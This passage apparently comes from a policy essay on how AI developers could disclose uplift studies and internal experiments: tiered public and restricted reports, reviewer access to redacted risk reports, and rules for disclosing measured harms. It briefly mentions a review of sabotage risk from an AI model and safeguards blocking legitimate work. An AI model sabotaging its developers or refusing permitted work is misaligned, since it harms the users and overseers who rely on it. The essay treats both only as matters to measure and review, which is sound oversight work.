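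Active Site asked an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security to assess the risks of publishing. The board authorised publication, and the paper appeared. Two of the trial's funders each had a seat on the board, and one of them was the Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers. Funders had no authority over the trial's design, but board members with a commercial interest should still not vote on whether a result becomes public.

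A company may keep study details secret for security or to protect its reputation, and outsiders can't easily tell which. Experts told Paskov and colleagues that researchers can give different readers different amounts of detail instead of choosing between openness and secrecy. The public version could state the number of participants, the time they had, the model and safeguards, the effect and its confidence interval, and any changes to the plan. A restricted version for a national institute and approved researchers could add the tasks, prompts, transcripts and grading rules. Very little of the public version would help an attacker, so developers have no good security reason to leave out the number of participants.

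Reviews of company risk reports already work in a similar way. Anthropic gave METR (2026) an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's published review also covered the redactions. In a separate review, METR tried to mark each conclusion that drew on non-public evidence. Readers still have to trust the reviewer, but they can see which conclusions depend on that trust. For an uplift study, the reviewer should also receive the original plan to compare with the report.

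### Should companies disclose their own experiments?

Lubin and Iyer propose requiring large platforms to record what each product experiment tested, which measures changed, and how the result affected the company's decision. Approved researchers or regulators would have regular access to these records, and the public would see the results later. Lubin and Iyer were thinking mainly of social media, and one of their examples is a leaked Facebook document describing a change to the ranking of posts that reduced misinformation about health and civic matters by 7–12%.

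The main attraction of having companies disclose their results is that they already have the evidence. An AI developer may know from its own rollout whether an assistant made people more productive or whether a new safeguard blocked legitimate work. Lubin and Iyer argue that privacy is a smaller problem than for other kinds of platform data, because experiments report averages for large groups. They would protect trade secrets by limiting disclosure to matters of public interest and delaying publication until the results no longer help competitors.

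A disclosure rule would be more useful if it covered only experiments that a company cites in a public claim or uses to decide whether to widen access or change a safeguard. A rule covering every test would overwhelm reviewers with experiments on button colours and greeting messages. Detailed results on safeguards should go only to a restricted group of readers, since they could help attackers find weaknesses.

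If companies had to disclose the harms they measure, they might stop measuring them. Lubin and Iyer's proposal partly addresses this by letting the law require companies to measure certain harms, such as hate speech and bullying on social media. For an AI assistant, the equivalent might be measuring serious errors in users' finished work and the share of legitimate requests that safeguards block.
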